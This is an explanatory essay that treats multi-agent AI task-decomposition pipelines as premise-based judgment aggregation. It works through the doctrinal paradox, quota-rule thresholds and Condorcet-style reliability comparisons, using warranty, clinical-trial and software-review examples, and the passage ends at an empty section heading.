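# Task decomposition across AI agents as premise-based judgment aggregation

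## What decomposition pipelines and premise-based procedures are

In task decomposition, a person or a program splits a hard question into smaller ones, different agents answer those, and a rule combines their answers into a reply to the original question. A decomposition pipeline is an AI system that works this way.

Courts and committees have long done something similar. Judgment aggregation theory studies how a group can combine its members' judgments on connected propositions into consistent group judgments. The philosopher Christian List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, describes it as a field shared by economics, philosophy, political science, law and computer science. In the premise-based procedure, one method from this field, the group votes on the reasons for a decision and then derives the decision from those votes. A group that uses it can adopt a conclusion that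 most of its members reject. A pipeline derives its answer in much the same way, so the results about courts and committees also apply to it, with some adjustments.

### A pipeline and its parts

Suppose a customer asks a manufacturer to repair a washing machine free of charge. Under the warranty, the manufacturer owes the repair if and only if the customer bought the machine less than two years ago and the fault comes from manufacture, not misuse. A pipeline could handle the claim with an orchestrator and two worker agents. The orchestrator is the agent or program that writes the subquestions and assigns them to the workers. It gives one worker the sales records and asks whether the customer bought the machine less than two years ago. It gives the other the technician's report and asks whether the fault comes from manufacture. If both answer yes, the orchestrator applies the warranty terms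 and replies that the manufacturer owes the repair. Neither worker has considered whether the manufacturer owes the repair, and neither had all the documents needed to decide that.

In judgment aggregation, the purchase date and the cause of the fault are premises, which are the propositions that the subquestions settle. The conclusion is the proposition that answers the main question. The warranty terms provide the connection rule, which determines the conclusion once the premises are settled. The final reply is the assembled answer.

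Factored cognition is a more ambitious version of the same idea. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the outline of a research project under way by 2018, describes it as an attempt to solve hard problems by combining "small and mostly context-free contributions" from agents who do not see the whole. The outline explains the hope with a thought experiment about the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. That is enough time to look up a fact but not to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose the person can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes but replies at once from the person's point of view. If every copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, there are 10,100 assistants in total, none of whom works for more than 15 minutes. Ought leaves open which tasks would stay out of reach however often this step was repeated.

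Ought wanted small tasks because training a machine learning system to deliberate requires records of people deliberating, and the only concrete way it knew to get them was to record explicit actions in narrow contexts. Its later tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer*, adds that when a system works through steps a person can understand, a supervisor can check the steps as well as the final result. The primer uses "recipe" to mean a program that describes how to break down a task.

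### How present systems divide the work

Recent systems often let a language model decide how to divide a task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the orchestrator-workers pattern, in which a model analyses the task, plans the subtasks, sends each to a worker model and merges the results. The guide recommends it for open-ended problems whose subtasks cannot be listed in advance, such as reorganising a large body of code. The AI developer Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its Research system follows this pattern, with a lead agent coordinating specialised subagents that work in parallel. The company also warned that such systems were then poorly suited to work in which all agents must share the same context or depend heavily on one another.

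Some dependence between subtasks is hard to avoid, and orchestrators handle it by ordering the work. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) instructs its orchestrator to send out all independent subtasks together and hold back those that need earlier results. The system in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) graphs the subtasks and their dependencies, then decides whether each subtask needs only one worker or a team, which could, for instance, debate or pool several answers.

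Pipelines also differ in what a worker gets to read. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that turns mathematics into machine-checkable proofs. Its workers run in isolation, without access to the orchestrator's conversation, and act only on the instructions, notes and files they receive. The notes can include a style guide or a list of statements already known to be false, with their counterexamples. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator also chooses the context for each subtask, and it can revise the assignment while the worker is still running.

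The orchestrator in that last system joins the answers by writing the final answer itself once it has enough verified evidence. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes an orchestrator that answers questions from a mine's dispatchers. It has no analytical tools of its own for mining. It plans, delegates to specialist agents, combines their results, and attaches to each reply a record of the calls behind it. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) divides this work between components, with one summarising the workers' reports and another checking the proposed answer against those reports and the original task.

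Some systems with an orchestrator and workers are not premise-based. In *ODSA* (2026), each worker receives the entire problem and returns a candidate solution, and the orchestrator directs further attempts and accepts one of the solutions. Each worker gives a whole-question judgment, an answer to the main question that does not pass through separate subanswers. The final answer is always one that some worker wrote, which a pipeline like the one for the warranty claim does not guarantee.

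### Three judges and two verdicts

The standard example in judgment aggregation comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who used it in 1986. A court of three judges must decide a breach-of-contract case. In List's version the judges face three propositions:

- P: The defendant had a contractual obligation not to do a certain thing.
- Q: The defendant did it.
- R: The defendant is liable for breach of contract.

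Under contract law, R is true if and only if P and Q are both true. All three judges accept this connection rule, but they disagree about the case.

| | P (obligation) | Q (action) | R (liability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the conclusion-based procedure, each judge decides R individually and the court votes only on R. The last column shows two noes and one yes, so the court finds the defendant not liable. Under the premise-based procedure, the court votes on P and Q and derives R by the connection rule. P passes with the votes of judges 1 and 2, and Q with those of judges 1 and 3, so the court finds the defendant liable. The judges hold the same views under both procedures, but the verdicts differ because different pairs of judges accept P and Q, and only judge 1 accepts both.

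Kornhauser named this clash the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit later generalized it as the discursive dilemma, which any group can face when it bases decisions on reasons. Mongin (2018) explains in *Judgment Aggregation* that the lawyers worried about a conflict between two methods, because the conclusion-based one respects the judges' final views while the premise-based one gives the court a rationale. Pettit's version, Mongin explains, shifts attention to the contradiction in the bottom row of the table, where the court accepts P, Q and the connection rule but rejects R.

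The pattern is not especially rare. A judge who accepts the rule can hold any of four combinations of views on P and Q, so a court of three has 64 possible tables. Six of them produce the paradox, so if all are equally likely, the chance of a paradox is about 9 percent. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculates that under the same assumption this chance approaches 25 percent as the group grows, and that it can go much higher or fall towards zero when some views are more likely than others. He also points out that people may overlook the paradox because a court that uses only one of the two procedures always reaches a consistent verdict, and the verdict does not show when the other procedure would have reversed it.

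### The theorem of 2002

One might hope that a cleverer way of voting would remove the clash. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that none can do so while meeting three modest-looking conditions. They consider a group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete, meaning that for every proposition the person accepts either it or its negation. They are also consistent, and they include whatever follows logically from them. The group's own judgments must have these same properties. The conditions on the procedure are:

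- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- Anonymity: all members' judgments have equal weight, so the result stays the same if members swap their judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure can satisfy all three and always yield group judgments with the required properties.

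Most of the proof is in the judges' table. P has two supporters, Q has two, and the negation of "P and Q" has two (judges 2 and 3). Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the court must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has not accepted the negation of "P and Q", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". But "P and Q" implies P, which it has not accepted either. The same argument works for larger courts with an odd number of judges if we add judges in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. In a court with an even number of judges, "P and Q" and its negation can have equal support, and the court would then have to accept both or neither.

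The premise-based procedure avoids the impossibility result by giving up systematicity, specifically the part that List calls independence. The court's judgment on R depends on the votes on P and Q, not on the judges' own views on R. The procedure keeps anonymity and universal domain. Its result is consistent as long as the premises are logically independent, and complete if they also settle every other proposition on the list. The conclusion-based procedure also violates systematicity, and it leaves the court with no collective judgment on P or Q.

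The drawback of this escape is that if the court voted on P and R and derived Q, it would have to declare that the defendant did not do the thing in question, although two of the three judges think he did. *Group knowledge and group rationality* (List, 2005) uses a parallel example to show that the outcome may depend as much on which propositions count as premises as on what the members believe.

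### The distributed procedure and its match with a pipeline

In the premise-based procedure, every judge votes on every premise. List also describes a distributed premise-based procedure, which splits the group into one subgroup per premise. Each subgroup specialises in its premise and decides it alone by majority vote, and the group derives the conclusion from the results. Specialists may judge their own premise better than generalists would, but fewer people vote on each one.

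This version violates anonymity as well as systematicity, since a member's judgment counts fully on one premise and not at all on the others. The outcome can therefore depend on who is assigned which premise. If judge 1 decides P and judge 2 decides Q, the defendant is not liable, but the verdict changes to liable if judge 3 decides Q instead. Of the six ways to assign P to one judge and Q to another, three result in liability.

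A pipeline corresponds to this procedure part by part.

| Distributed premise-based procedure | Pipeline | The warranty claim |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Answer to the main question | The manufacturer owes a free repair |
| Premises | Propositions that the subquestions settle | Purchase within two years; fault from manufacture |
| Choice of premises and specialists | The orchestrator's plan | Sales records to one worker, technician's report to another |
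| Subgroup of specialists | Worker or team on one subquestion | One worker for each |
| Majority vote in the subgroup | The worker's answer, or the team's pooled answer | Yes; yes |
| Connection rule | Rule for joining the subanswers | Warranty terms |
| Derived judgment | Assembled answer | "The manufacturer owes the repair" |

Decomposition pipelines match premise-based procedures most closely when a system assigns a team to a subtask and pools its answers, as *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* allows. A single worker is a subgroup of one, and List's worked example gives each premise to one person. The match is looser when workers return paragraphs, as they often do, where a judge returns a yes or a no. Workers may also express degrees of confidence, which List and Pettit deliberately set aside. And when one subtask waits for the result of another, an early mistake can change the later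 question, which cannot happen when specialists judge fixed propositions separately.

Two further differences affect how far the theory carries over.

One difference is that every judge in the table has a view on the conclusion, R, while the worker with the sales records may have no view on whether the manufacturer owes a repair. This is why we can say that most of the court rejects its own verdict. If the worker knows the warranty terms, it can infer that the answer is no when the purchase is too old, but it cannot tell when the purchase is recent. To find out whether such a worker endorses the conclusion, someone has to ask it directly, and its reply may depend on whether it has seen only its own evidence or everyone's. One advantage is that a worker that does not know what its answer is for cannot misreport it to steer the conclusion. Judge 3, who believes that the defendant did the thing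 in question but opposes liability, could block the premise-based verdict by voting insincerely against Q.

The other difference is where the connection rule comes from. The judges take it from contract law, and the warranty-claim pipeline takes it from a written document. For a question such as whether a city should build a tram line, no text states which subquestions settle the matter or how to combine them, so the orchestrator has to devise a rule or merge the reports without stating one. In Mongin's two models of the court, the judges either vote on the law as a further premise or take it for granted and apply it. Neither model fits a pipeline whose orchestrator writes the rule, because the workers do not vote on the rule or accept it beforehand, and a worker that runs in isolation may never read it.

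## How a pipeline reaches a conclusion that none of its agents accepts

In the breach-of-contract case, one of the three judges agreed with the verdict that the premise votes produced. With three premises instead of two, a group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects.

### The drug-trial example

A hospital wants to know whether a clinical trial supports giving a drug to patients over 70. Its pipeline has to judge the proposition R, "this trial supports giving the drug to patients over 70", and treats R as true if and only if three premises are all true:

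- P1: The researchers properly randomised the trial, so that chance alone decided which patients received the drug.
- P2: The benefit is large enough to matter.
- P3: The result carries over to patients over 70.

Three agents judge every premise, and all of them accept the connection rule. Agent 1 thinks the doctors could guess who would receive the drug. Agent 2 finds the benefit too small, and agent 3 thinks the trial enrolled too few older patients.

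| | P1 (randomisation) | P2 (benefit) | P3 (over 70) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the pipeline concludes that the trial supports giving the drug, even though all three agents think it does not.

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes the same pattern in an employee-owned company. The employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution, and they agree to do so if the danger is serious, the protection effective and the loss bearable. Each of three employees rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet a chairperson who took a vote on each condition and derived the decision from the results would announce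 that the group had chosen it. Pettit adds that a group can settle several issues over time and later face a question that those earlier decisions already answer. The same can happen in a pipeline that stores subanswers and reuses them for later questions.

The group could also keep its vote against the conclusion and give up a premise. But in the drug trial, the agents agree only that some premise is false. Each premise has two supporters, so the vote counts give no reason to drop one premise over another.

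### Why two premises are not enough

If n agents all accept the connection rule and two premises both pass by majority, at least one agent accepts both premises and therefore accepts R. If every agent rejected R, each would have to reject at least one premise, which would give at least n votes against the premises in total. But a premise passes only if fewer than n/2 agents vote against it, so two passing premises receive fewer than n votes against them in total.

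With three premises, each can again receive any whole number of noes below n/2 and still pass. Three agents, or any group of five or more, can therefore cast at least n noes in total, so every agent can reject a premise while all three premises pass. In the drug trial, n is 3 and each premise receives one no. Four agents cannot do this with three premises. A majority of four is three, so each premise can receive only one no, and at least one agent must accept all three premises.

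The proof also depends on the agents accepting the connection rule, because a disputed rule has the same effect as an additional premise. Suppose the hospital drops P3 from the rule. Agent 1 rejects P1, agent 2 rejects P2, and agent 3 accepts both but rejects R because it thinks the rule should have included side effects. Two of the three agents accept each premise and two accept the rule, but none accepts R.

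A pipeline can also reject a conclusion that all its agents accept. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) gives an example in which a conclusion is true exactly when at least one of three premises is true. Each of three agents accepts a different premise and rejects the other two, so all three accept the conclusion. But every premise fails by two votes to one, so the premise-based procedure rejects the conclusion. This violates unanimity, the condition that a group accepts whatever all its members accept. In the same way, a pipeline that reviews software could report no security flaws even though each of its three agents found a different one, if it counted only flaws that at least two agents had confirmed.

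### How large a majority is enough

A pipeline can prevent unanimous rejection by requiring more than a simple majority on each premise. Suppose n agents vote on k premises, and the pipeline accepts a premise only if more than (k − 1)/k of the agents accept it. If every premise passes, each has fewer than n/k votes against it, so all k together have fewer than n. At least one agent therefore accepts every premise, and so accepts R. With two premises, the threshold is more than half, which is why a simple majority was enough. With three, it is more than two thirds, and the votes in the drug trial fall just short.

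To guarantee that most agents accept R, rather than just one, the pipeline can require more than a fraction 1 − 1/(2k) of them to accept each premise. Fewer than n/(2k) agents then reject each premise, so fewer than n/2 reject at least one of the k premises. The remaining majority accepts every premise and therefore accepts R.

| Premises | Share on each premise for one agent to accept R | Votes needed out of 9 | Share on each premise for a majority to accept R | Votes needed out of 9 |
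|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | More than 1/2 | 5 | More than 3/4 | 7 |
| 3 | More than 2/3 | 7 | More than 5/6 | 8 |
| 5 | More than 4/5 | 8 | More than 9/10 | 9 |
| 10 | More than 9/10 | 9 | More than 19/20 | 9 |

Both thresholds follow from a theorem in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007). A quota rule accepts a proposition when the number of its supporters reaches a threshold, which can differ between propositions. A minimal inconsistent set is a set of propositions that cannot all be true together but could be if any one were removed. To keep the group's judgments consistent, the thresholds in every such set must add up to more than n(k − 1), where n is the number of agents and k is the number of propositions in the set.

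When all agents accept the connection rule, the k premises and the negation of R form a minimal inconsistent set of k + 1 propositions, so their thresholds must add up to more than nk. If the negation of R needs all n votes, the premise thresholds must add up to more than n(k − 1), an average of more than (k − 1)/k of the agents per premise. If the negation of R needs only half the votes, that average must be more than 1 − 1/(2k).

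Two published examples fall between these thresholds. List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, describes four agents who judge three premises. Three agents each reject a different premise and the fourth accepts them all, so every premise has 75 percent support, yet 75 percent of the agents reject the conclusion. That level of support for each premise ensures that at least one agent accepts the conclusion, but not that a majority does. Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, describe a city council of seven that will build a harbour site if there is enough demand and a nearby marine reserve would not suffer badly. Five members accept each premise, but only three accept both. Six votes on each premise would have guaranteed a majority for building.

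High thresholds leave more questions open. Dietrich and List prove that a quota rule always settles a proposition only if the thresholds for the proposition and its negation add up to at most n + 1. With nine agents and a threshold of eight for accepting each premise, the threshold for rejecting a premise can be at most two. If it is higher, the pipeline will sometimes leave a premise undecided. The problem grows with the number of premises, because the required share of agents approaches unanimity, which List notes is rare in practice.

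Hartmann and Sprenger also discuss a procedure that avoids unanimous rejection without special thresholds. It compares the members' complete sets of judgments and adopts the most common one, so the result is always a set that at least one member holds. In the drug trial, it would reject R however the three-way tie was broken. But every agent has to judge every premise, which defeats much of the purpose of dividing the work.

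### One worker per premise

When each worker judges only its own premise, a pipeline needs only two workers to reach a conclusion that both reject. In the version of the drug trial without P3, for example, worker A judges P1 and worker B judges P2.

| | P1 (randomisation) | P2 (benefit) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No, but nobody asks | No, but nobody asks |
| Worker B | No, but nobody asks | Yes | No, but nobody asks |
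| Pipeline | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If both workers had voted on both premises, each premise would have tied and neither would have passed. The pipeline records only two yes votes, and it would record the same two if both workers accepted both premises and R, so counting votes cannot reveal the problem. Raising the threshold does not help, because every worker that judged a premise accepted it. To detect the problem, someone has to ask the workers about R or about the premise each did not judge.

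Dividing the votes also makes it more common for the pipeline to accept a conclusion that every agent rejects. Three agents with a yes or no view on each of three premises can produce 512 different tables. If all the agents vote on all the premises, the pipeline accepts R in 64 tables, and every agent rejects R in six of those. If each agent votes on only one premise, the pipeline still accepts R in 64 tables, but every agent rejects R in 27 of them. These counts only illustrate the effect of dividing the votes, because they treat all tables as equally likely, which they would not be for real agents that read the same trial.

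As in the court, the outcome also depends on who judges which premise. There are six ways to give each agent in the drug trial a different premise, and the pipeline accepts R only in the two where no agent receives the premise it rejects.

### Rejecting R, having no view, and lacking evidence

An agent that does not accept R may reject it or may have no judgment on it. The agents in the drug trial reject R because each believes that one of the premises is false. A worker that has read only the randomisation records can accept P1 but neither accepts nor rejects R. Its position is similar to that of the worker with the sales records in the warranty claim.

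In List's paper on supermajorities, an agent can believe neither a proposition nor its negation. If every worker is in this position on the conclusion R, the pipeline reaches a conclusion that none of them accepts, although none opposes it. This is a normal result of dividing the work. A yes-or-no question about R would hide the difference between rejecting R and having no view on it, because a worker that cannot tell might answer no.

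An agent may also reject R for lack of evidence. Suppose agent 3 doubted P3 only because it had not seen a separate analysis of the older patients. Once it reads the analysis, it accepts P3 and therefore R. It endorses R on all the evidence, though not on its own evidence alone. New evidence can also lead an agent to reject a premise it had accepted. A worker that assumed proper randomisation may read the records and decide that P1 is false.

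The hospital can tell these cases apart by asking each agent about R twice, once with the agent's own evidence and once with everyone's. If a worker that had no view the first time endorses R the second time, the pipeline has combined information that no single worker had. If the agents still reject R, they disagree about how to read the evidence or about the connection rule, and giving them more documents will not resolve the disagreement. R could still be true, and whether it could be justified is a separate question.

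### How often the paradox occurs

List's calculations concern the two-premise paradox, in which a majority rejects the conclusion, but never the whole group. The table gives the probability of this paradox by group size. In one column, each member is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on P and Q. The other column is his scenario 8, in which each member has a 33 percent chance of accepting both, a 33 percent chance of accepting only P, a 33 percent chance of accepting only Q, and a 1 percent chance of rejecting both.

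| Members | All four combinations equally likely | Scenario 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0938 | 0.2156 |
| 11 | 0.2157 | 0.6188 |
| 31 | 0.2487 | 0.9104 |
| 101 | About 0.25 | 0.9989 |

With equal chances, the probability of the paradox levels off at the 25 percent mentioned earlier as the group grows. In scenario 8 it approaches certainty, because each premise is expected to be accepted by about two thirds of the members but both premises by only one third, and the actual shares in a large group are close to the expected ones. Small differences in the members' views can decide whether the paradox occurs in a large group. Suppose each member has a 20 percent chance of accepting only P and the same chance of accepting only Q. As the group grows, the probability of the paradox approaches certainty if the chance of accepting both premises is 49 percent, and zero if it is 51 percent.

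The paradox can occur even when members are fairly reliable. If both premises are true and each member judges each one correctly with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.71, the chance of a paradox approaches certainty as the group grows. For k premises, the upper limit is the kth root of 0.5, which is about 0.79 for three premises and 0.93 for ten. List assumes here that a member's judgments on different premises are independent. If members who are right about one premise are always right about the others, the paradox cannot occur.

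Unanimous rejection is much rarer when all agents vote on all premises. With three agents, three premises and all combinations of views equally likely, it occurs in six of the 512 possible tables, or about 1.2 percent. In a larger group every additional agent must also reject R, and for 31 agents the chance cannot exceed (7/8)³¹, or about 1.6 percent. Real groups can still come close to it. List cites a study of a 1990 California referendum in which voters accepted two environmental propositions and rejected a third, though fewer than 6 percent of the sampled voters had supported that combination.

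Liu and Xia (2022) extend the analysis in *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes* to any number of premises, any connection rule and any quota rule. They let the agents' underlying views be correlated and assume only that random errors are independent. Under mild conditions, as the number of agents n grows, the likelihood of a paradox is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or stays above some positive level. The 1/√n case arises only when the conclusion matches a single premise or its negation. For a conclusion like R, which depends on several premises, adding agents therefore either removes the paradox quickly or fails to remove it.

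### When the agents are copies of one model

A pipeline may use several copies of one language model where a court would have several judges. If the copies read the same documents and always give the same answers, the drug-trial pattern cannot arise, because they all accept and reject the same premises. Any disagreement has to come from randomness in the model's output, different instructions or different evidence.

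*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) distinguishes repeated samples of one model from distinct models or separately prompted instances. Its own samples are generated in parallel by one model at a fixed level of randomness. List's calculations assume that all members have the same probabilities and judge independently, so they fit such samples better than they fit most committees. A builder could run the model a hundred times on all three premises and count how often each combination of answers occurs. If each premise receives a yes in two thirds of the runs but few runs accept all three, adding runs will make a majority for each premise more certain, while most runs will still reject R. The conflict then comes from variation in one model's answers rather than from settled disagreement between agents.

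Copies of a model that are given different documents can disagree much as different agents do, and their judgments can match the drug-trial table exactly. Because the copies share their training, they will probably agree more once each has all the evidence, though randomness can still make them disagree.

The proofs about thresholds assume that each agent's judgments are consistent, but a model's judgments may be inconsistent across separate calls. A model could accept P1, P2 and P3 in three calls and reject R in a fourth. A pipeline built from that model alone could then conclude R even though the model rejects it, and requiring a unanimous vote on every premise would not prevent this.

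Agreement between copies of one model is also weaker evidence than agreement between different models. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small groups of language models discussed questions and agreed on estimates. Combining the groups' estimates was more accurate than pooling many more independent judgments, but groups of three copies of one model did not show these gains. The experiments tested estimates, not votes on premises, but the concern also applies to thresholds. If eight of nine consistent copies accept each premise in the drug trial, most of them accept R, but the copies that accept a premise may all be making the same mistake.

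## When answering in parts is more reliable in theory

All three agents in the drug trial reject R, but R could still be true. To find out how often a procedure gets the right answer, theorists use a model named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who analysed jury decisions in eighteenth-century France.

### The Condorcet model

In its simplest form, n agents vote on one proposition that is in fact either true or false. List measures an agent by its positive reliability, the chance that it accepts the proposition if it is true, and its negative reliability, the chance that it does not accept it if it is false. The model rests on two assumptions:

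- Competence: all agents have the same positive and negative reliability, r, which is above 0.5 and below 1.
- Independence: given whether the proposition is true, one agent's mistake makes another agent's mistake neither more nor less likely.

The majority is then almost certain to be right if the group is large enough (Condorcet's jury theorem), because the share of correct votes will be close to r, which is more than half. Small groups gain too. For example, a majority of five agents is right 99.1 percent of the time if each agent is right 90 percent of the time.

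If some agents are more reliable than others, a vote can still outperform the best agent, but List notes that each agent's vote needs a weight proportional to log(r/(1 − r)), where r is the agent's reliability. An agent with a reliability of 0.9 would count as much as two agents with a reliability of 0.75 each.

For a conclusion with several premises, the model also needs the assumption that an agent's judgments on different premises are independent. Each agent works out R from its own judgments on the premises. If R requires k premises and all of them are true, an agent accepts R only if it judges all k correctly, which happens with probability r^k. With three premises and a reliability of 0.9, that is 72.9 percent.

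### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

When a large group votes on R directly, it detects a true R only if each agent is more likely than not to accept it. This requires r to exceed the earlier limit, the kth root of 0.5 (about 0.71 for two premises and 0.79 for three). Below that level, adding voters makes the group less likely to accept a true R. When the group votes on the premises, an r above 0.5 is enough.

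The difference is already large with five agents. The table gives the model's results for the three-premise drug trial, with agents at two levels of reliability.

| Chance that the group accepts R | Vote on premises, r = 0.9 | Vote on R, r = 0.9 | Vote on premises, r = 0.75 | Vote on R, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 97.5% | 87.3% | 72.0% | 35.6% |
| Exactly one premise false | 0.84% | 0.47% | 8.3% | 2.2% |

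With 51 agents and a reliability of 0.75, the premise-based procedure accepts a true R more than 99.9 percent of the time, while the conclusion-based procedure accepts it only about 13 percent of the time. These figures are illustrations, since real agents reading the same trial would not satisfy the assumptions exactly.

The conclusion-based procedure does better in the bottom row. If one premise is false, the premise-based procedure accepts R when most agents misjudge that premise and most agents accept each of the other two. The conclusion-based procedure accepts R only if at least three of the five agents each misjudge the false premise and judge both of the others correctly, which is less likely.

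Whether the extra false acceptances matter depends on how bad they are compared with false rejections. Suppose R is as likely to be true as to fail on exactly one premise. With a reliability of 0.9, the hospital should prefer the premise vote unless wrongly accepting R is more than 27 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. With a reliability of 0.75, the threshold drops to six times.

In the model, the higher thresholds discussed in the previous section also make a pipeline less likely to accept a true R. With five agents and three premises, a pipeline needs four votes on each premise to guarantee that at least one agent accepts R, and all five to guarantee that most do. At a reliability of 0.9, it would accept a true R 77.5 percent of the time with the four-vote threshold and 20.6 percent with the five-vote threshold, compared with 97.5 percent for simple majorities. With either higher threshold,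 it would accept R at most 0.04 percent of the time when one premise is false. A hospital might use these thresholds for a dangerous drug, but it would have to leave many sound trials undecided.

### Right answers and right reasons

A group can correctly reject R and still misjudge the premises. Suppose the researchers randomised the trial properly but the benefit is too small to matter. If most agents think the randomisation failed and the benefit is large, the pipeline's conclusion that the trial does not support giving the drug is correct, but only because the error about randomisation offsets the error about the benefit.

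The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz therefore distinguished reaching the truth for the right reasons from reaching it by any route. List reports their finding that the premise-based procedure is always at least as good when the reasons have to be right. It succeeds if a majority is correct on each premise, even if different agents make up the majorities, as they did in the court. The conclusion-based procedure succeeds only if the same majority is correct on every premise, in which case the premise-based procedure succeeds too. For five agents with a reliability of 0.9, the chance of being right for the right reasons is 97.5 percent with the premise-based procedure and 87.3 percent with the conclusion-based one, whichever premises are true.

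If a correct verdict on R counts however the group reaches it, which procedure is more reliable depends on whether R is true. Anyone who accepts R must accept every premise, so a majority for R implies a majority for each premise. The premise-based procedure therefore accepts R whenever the conclusion-based procedure does. It is still at least as reliable when R is true, but the conclusion-based procedure is at least as reliable when R is false.

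When one true premise is enough for the conclusion, separate votes on the premises are instead more reliable if the conclusion is false. In the software review, for example, any one flaw makes the software insecure. Suppose five agents, each 90 percent reliable, check for three possible flaws. If the software has none of them, a single vote on whether it is insecure produces a false alarm 12.7 percent of the time, while separate votes on the flaws produce one only 2.5 percent of the time. If it has exactly one, the single vote is correct 99.5 percent of the time and the separate votes are correct 99.2 percent of the time.

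Hartmann and Sprenger argue that reasons matter most when someone can contest a decision or when the decision-maker's reputation is at stake. Even an unsuitable job applicant may challenge a rejection that rests on a false reason. In a pipeline that stores its subanswers, a wrong reason can also cause later errors. If the hospital's pipeline wrongly records that the randomisation failed, it may later reject a different, sound conclusion from the same trial.

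### How far the advantage generalises

Hartmann and Sprenger also think that Bovens and Rabinowicz made the comparison too easy for the premise-based procedure. When Bovens and Rabinowicz tested whether a vote on complete sets of judgments finds the right reasons, they required an absolute majority for one set and counted every case without one as a failure. A fairer comparison uses the procedure that avoided unanimous rejection in the previous section, which adopts the most common set. In the five-agent example with a reliability of 0.9, this procedure finds the correct set about 94 percent of the time if it breaks ties at random, compared with 87.3 percent when an absolute majority is required. The premise-based procedure still does better, at 97.5 percent, but by a much smaller margin.

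They prove that the premise-based procedure judges the whole set of propositions correctly more often than any other unbiased procedure. A procedure is unbiased if it treats yes and no alike, so that if every agent reverses its answer on a premise, and the connection rule changes to match, the group's answer on that premise also reverses. The theorem holds for any number of logically independent premises, any connection rule by which they settle the conclusion, and any odd number of agents. It also holds when some premises are more probable than others, or when one premise makes another more likely.

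Hartmann and Sprenger show that an unbiased procedure has the same chance of success whichever set of propositions is true. Its reliability therefore does not depend on how probable each set was before the vote, so they can treat all sets as equally likely. The best choice is then the set that the votes make most probable. Because the agents are equally reliable and judge independently, that set contains the majority view on each premise, which is what the premise-based procedure selects.

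The theorem does not cover agents that judge some premises better than others. It also requires reliability above 0.5, below which the premise-based procedure does worse than adopting the most common set. The restriction to unbiased procedures excludes the higher thresholds above, which make a premise harder to accept than to reject. A hospital that has good reason to doubt R in advance, or fears false acceptances more than false rejections, may well do better with a biased procedure. Hartmann and Sprenger add that the gain over adopting the most common set is often small, and that a committee may struggle to defend a set of judgments that very few of its members hold.

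### Small groups of weak agents

The theorem concerns getting every proposition right. In *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009) instead study how often a group gets the conclusion right, whether or not it judges the premises correctly. They find that the premise-based procedure does worse than the alternatives in small groups of weak agents, because a premise can win a majority by chance, which leads the group to accept R too often.

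With two premises that are each true half the time and three agents that each have a reliability of 0.56, the premise-based procedure gets R right 67.4 percent of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 70.8 percent. A program that always answered no would be right 75 percent of the time, because R is true in only a quarter of cases. A builder with weak agents should therefore compare the pipeline with this program as well as with a vote on R.

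For larger groups, the paper compares procedures that differ in how much weight they give to the votes on the premises and the votes on R. One of them, the majority fusion operator, weights the votes on R and on each premise equally. It accepts R if, for each premise, the yes votes on that premise and on R together outnumber the no votes. With two premises, this procedure detects a true R in large groups if r exceeds about 0.618, compared with 0.5 for the premise-based procedure and 0.707 for the conclusion-based procedure. If r is below a procedure's threshold, a large group using that procedure rejects R almost every time, like the program that always answers no.

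Hartmann and colleagues also varied the penalties for errors. In one calculation, 11 agents with a reliability of 0.7 judged two premises that were each true 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned one point, a false rejection earned none, and a false acceptance lost either half a point or a full point. The premise-based procedure had the highest expected score in both versions. In another calculation, the two premises tended to be true or false together. This correlation made little difference by itself, though for seven agents with a reliability of 0.6, giving the votes on R some weight helped slightly.

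Instead of only counting votes, an orchestrator could use Bayes' rule to combine them with the agents' reliability and the prior probability of the premises. Hartmann and colleagues found that for typical values, the premise-based procedure came very close to this theoretical optimum. Reaching the optimum also requires knowing how reliable the agents are. An orchestrator that overestimated their reliability would follow the majority on each premise and do about as well as the premise-based procedure, while one that underestimated it could do much worse.

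### When the rejected conclusion is the true one

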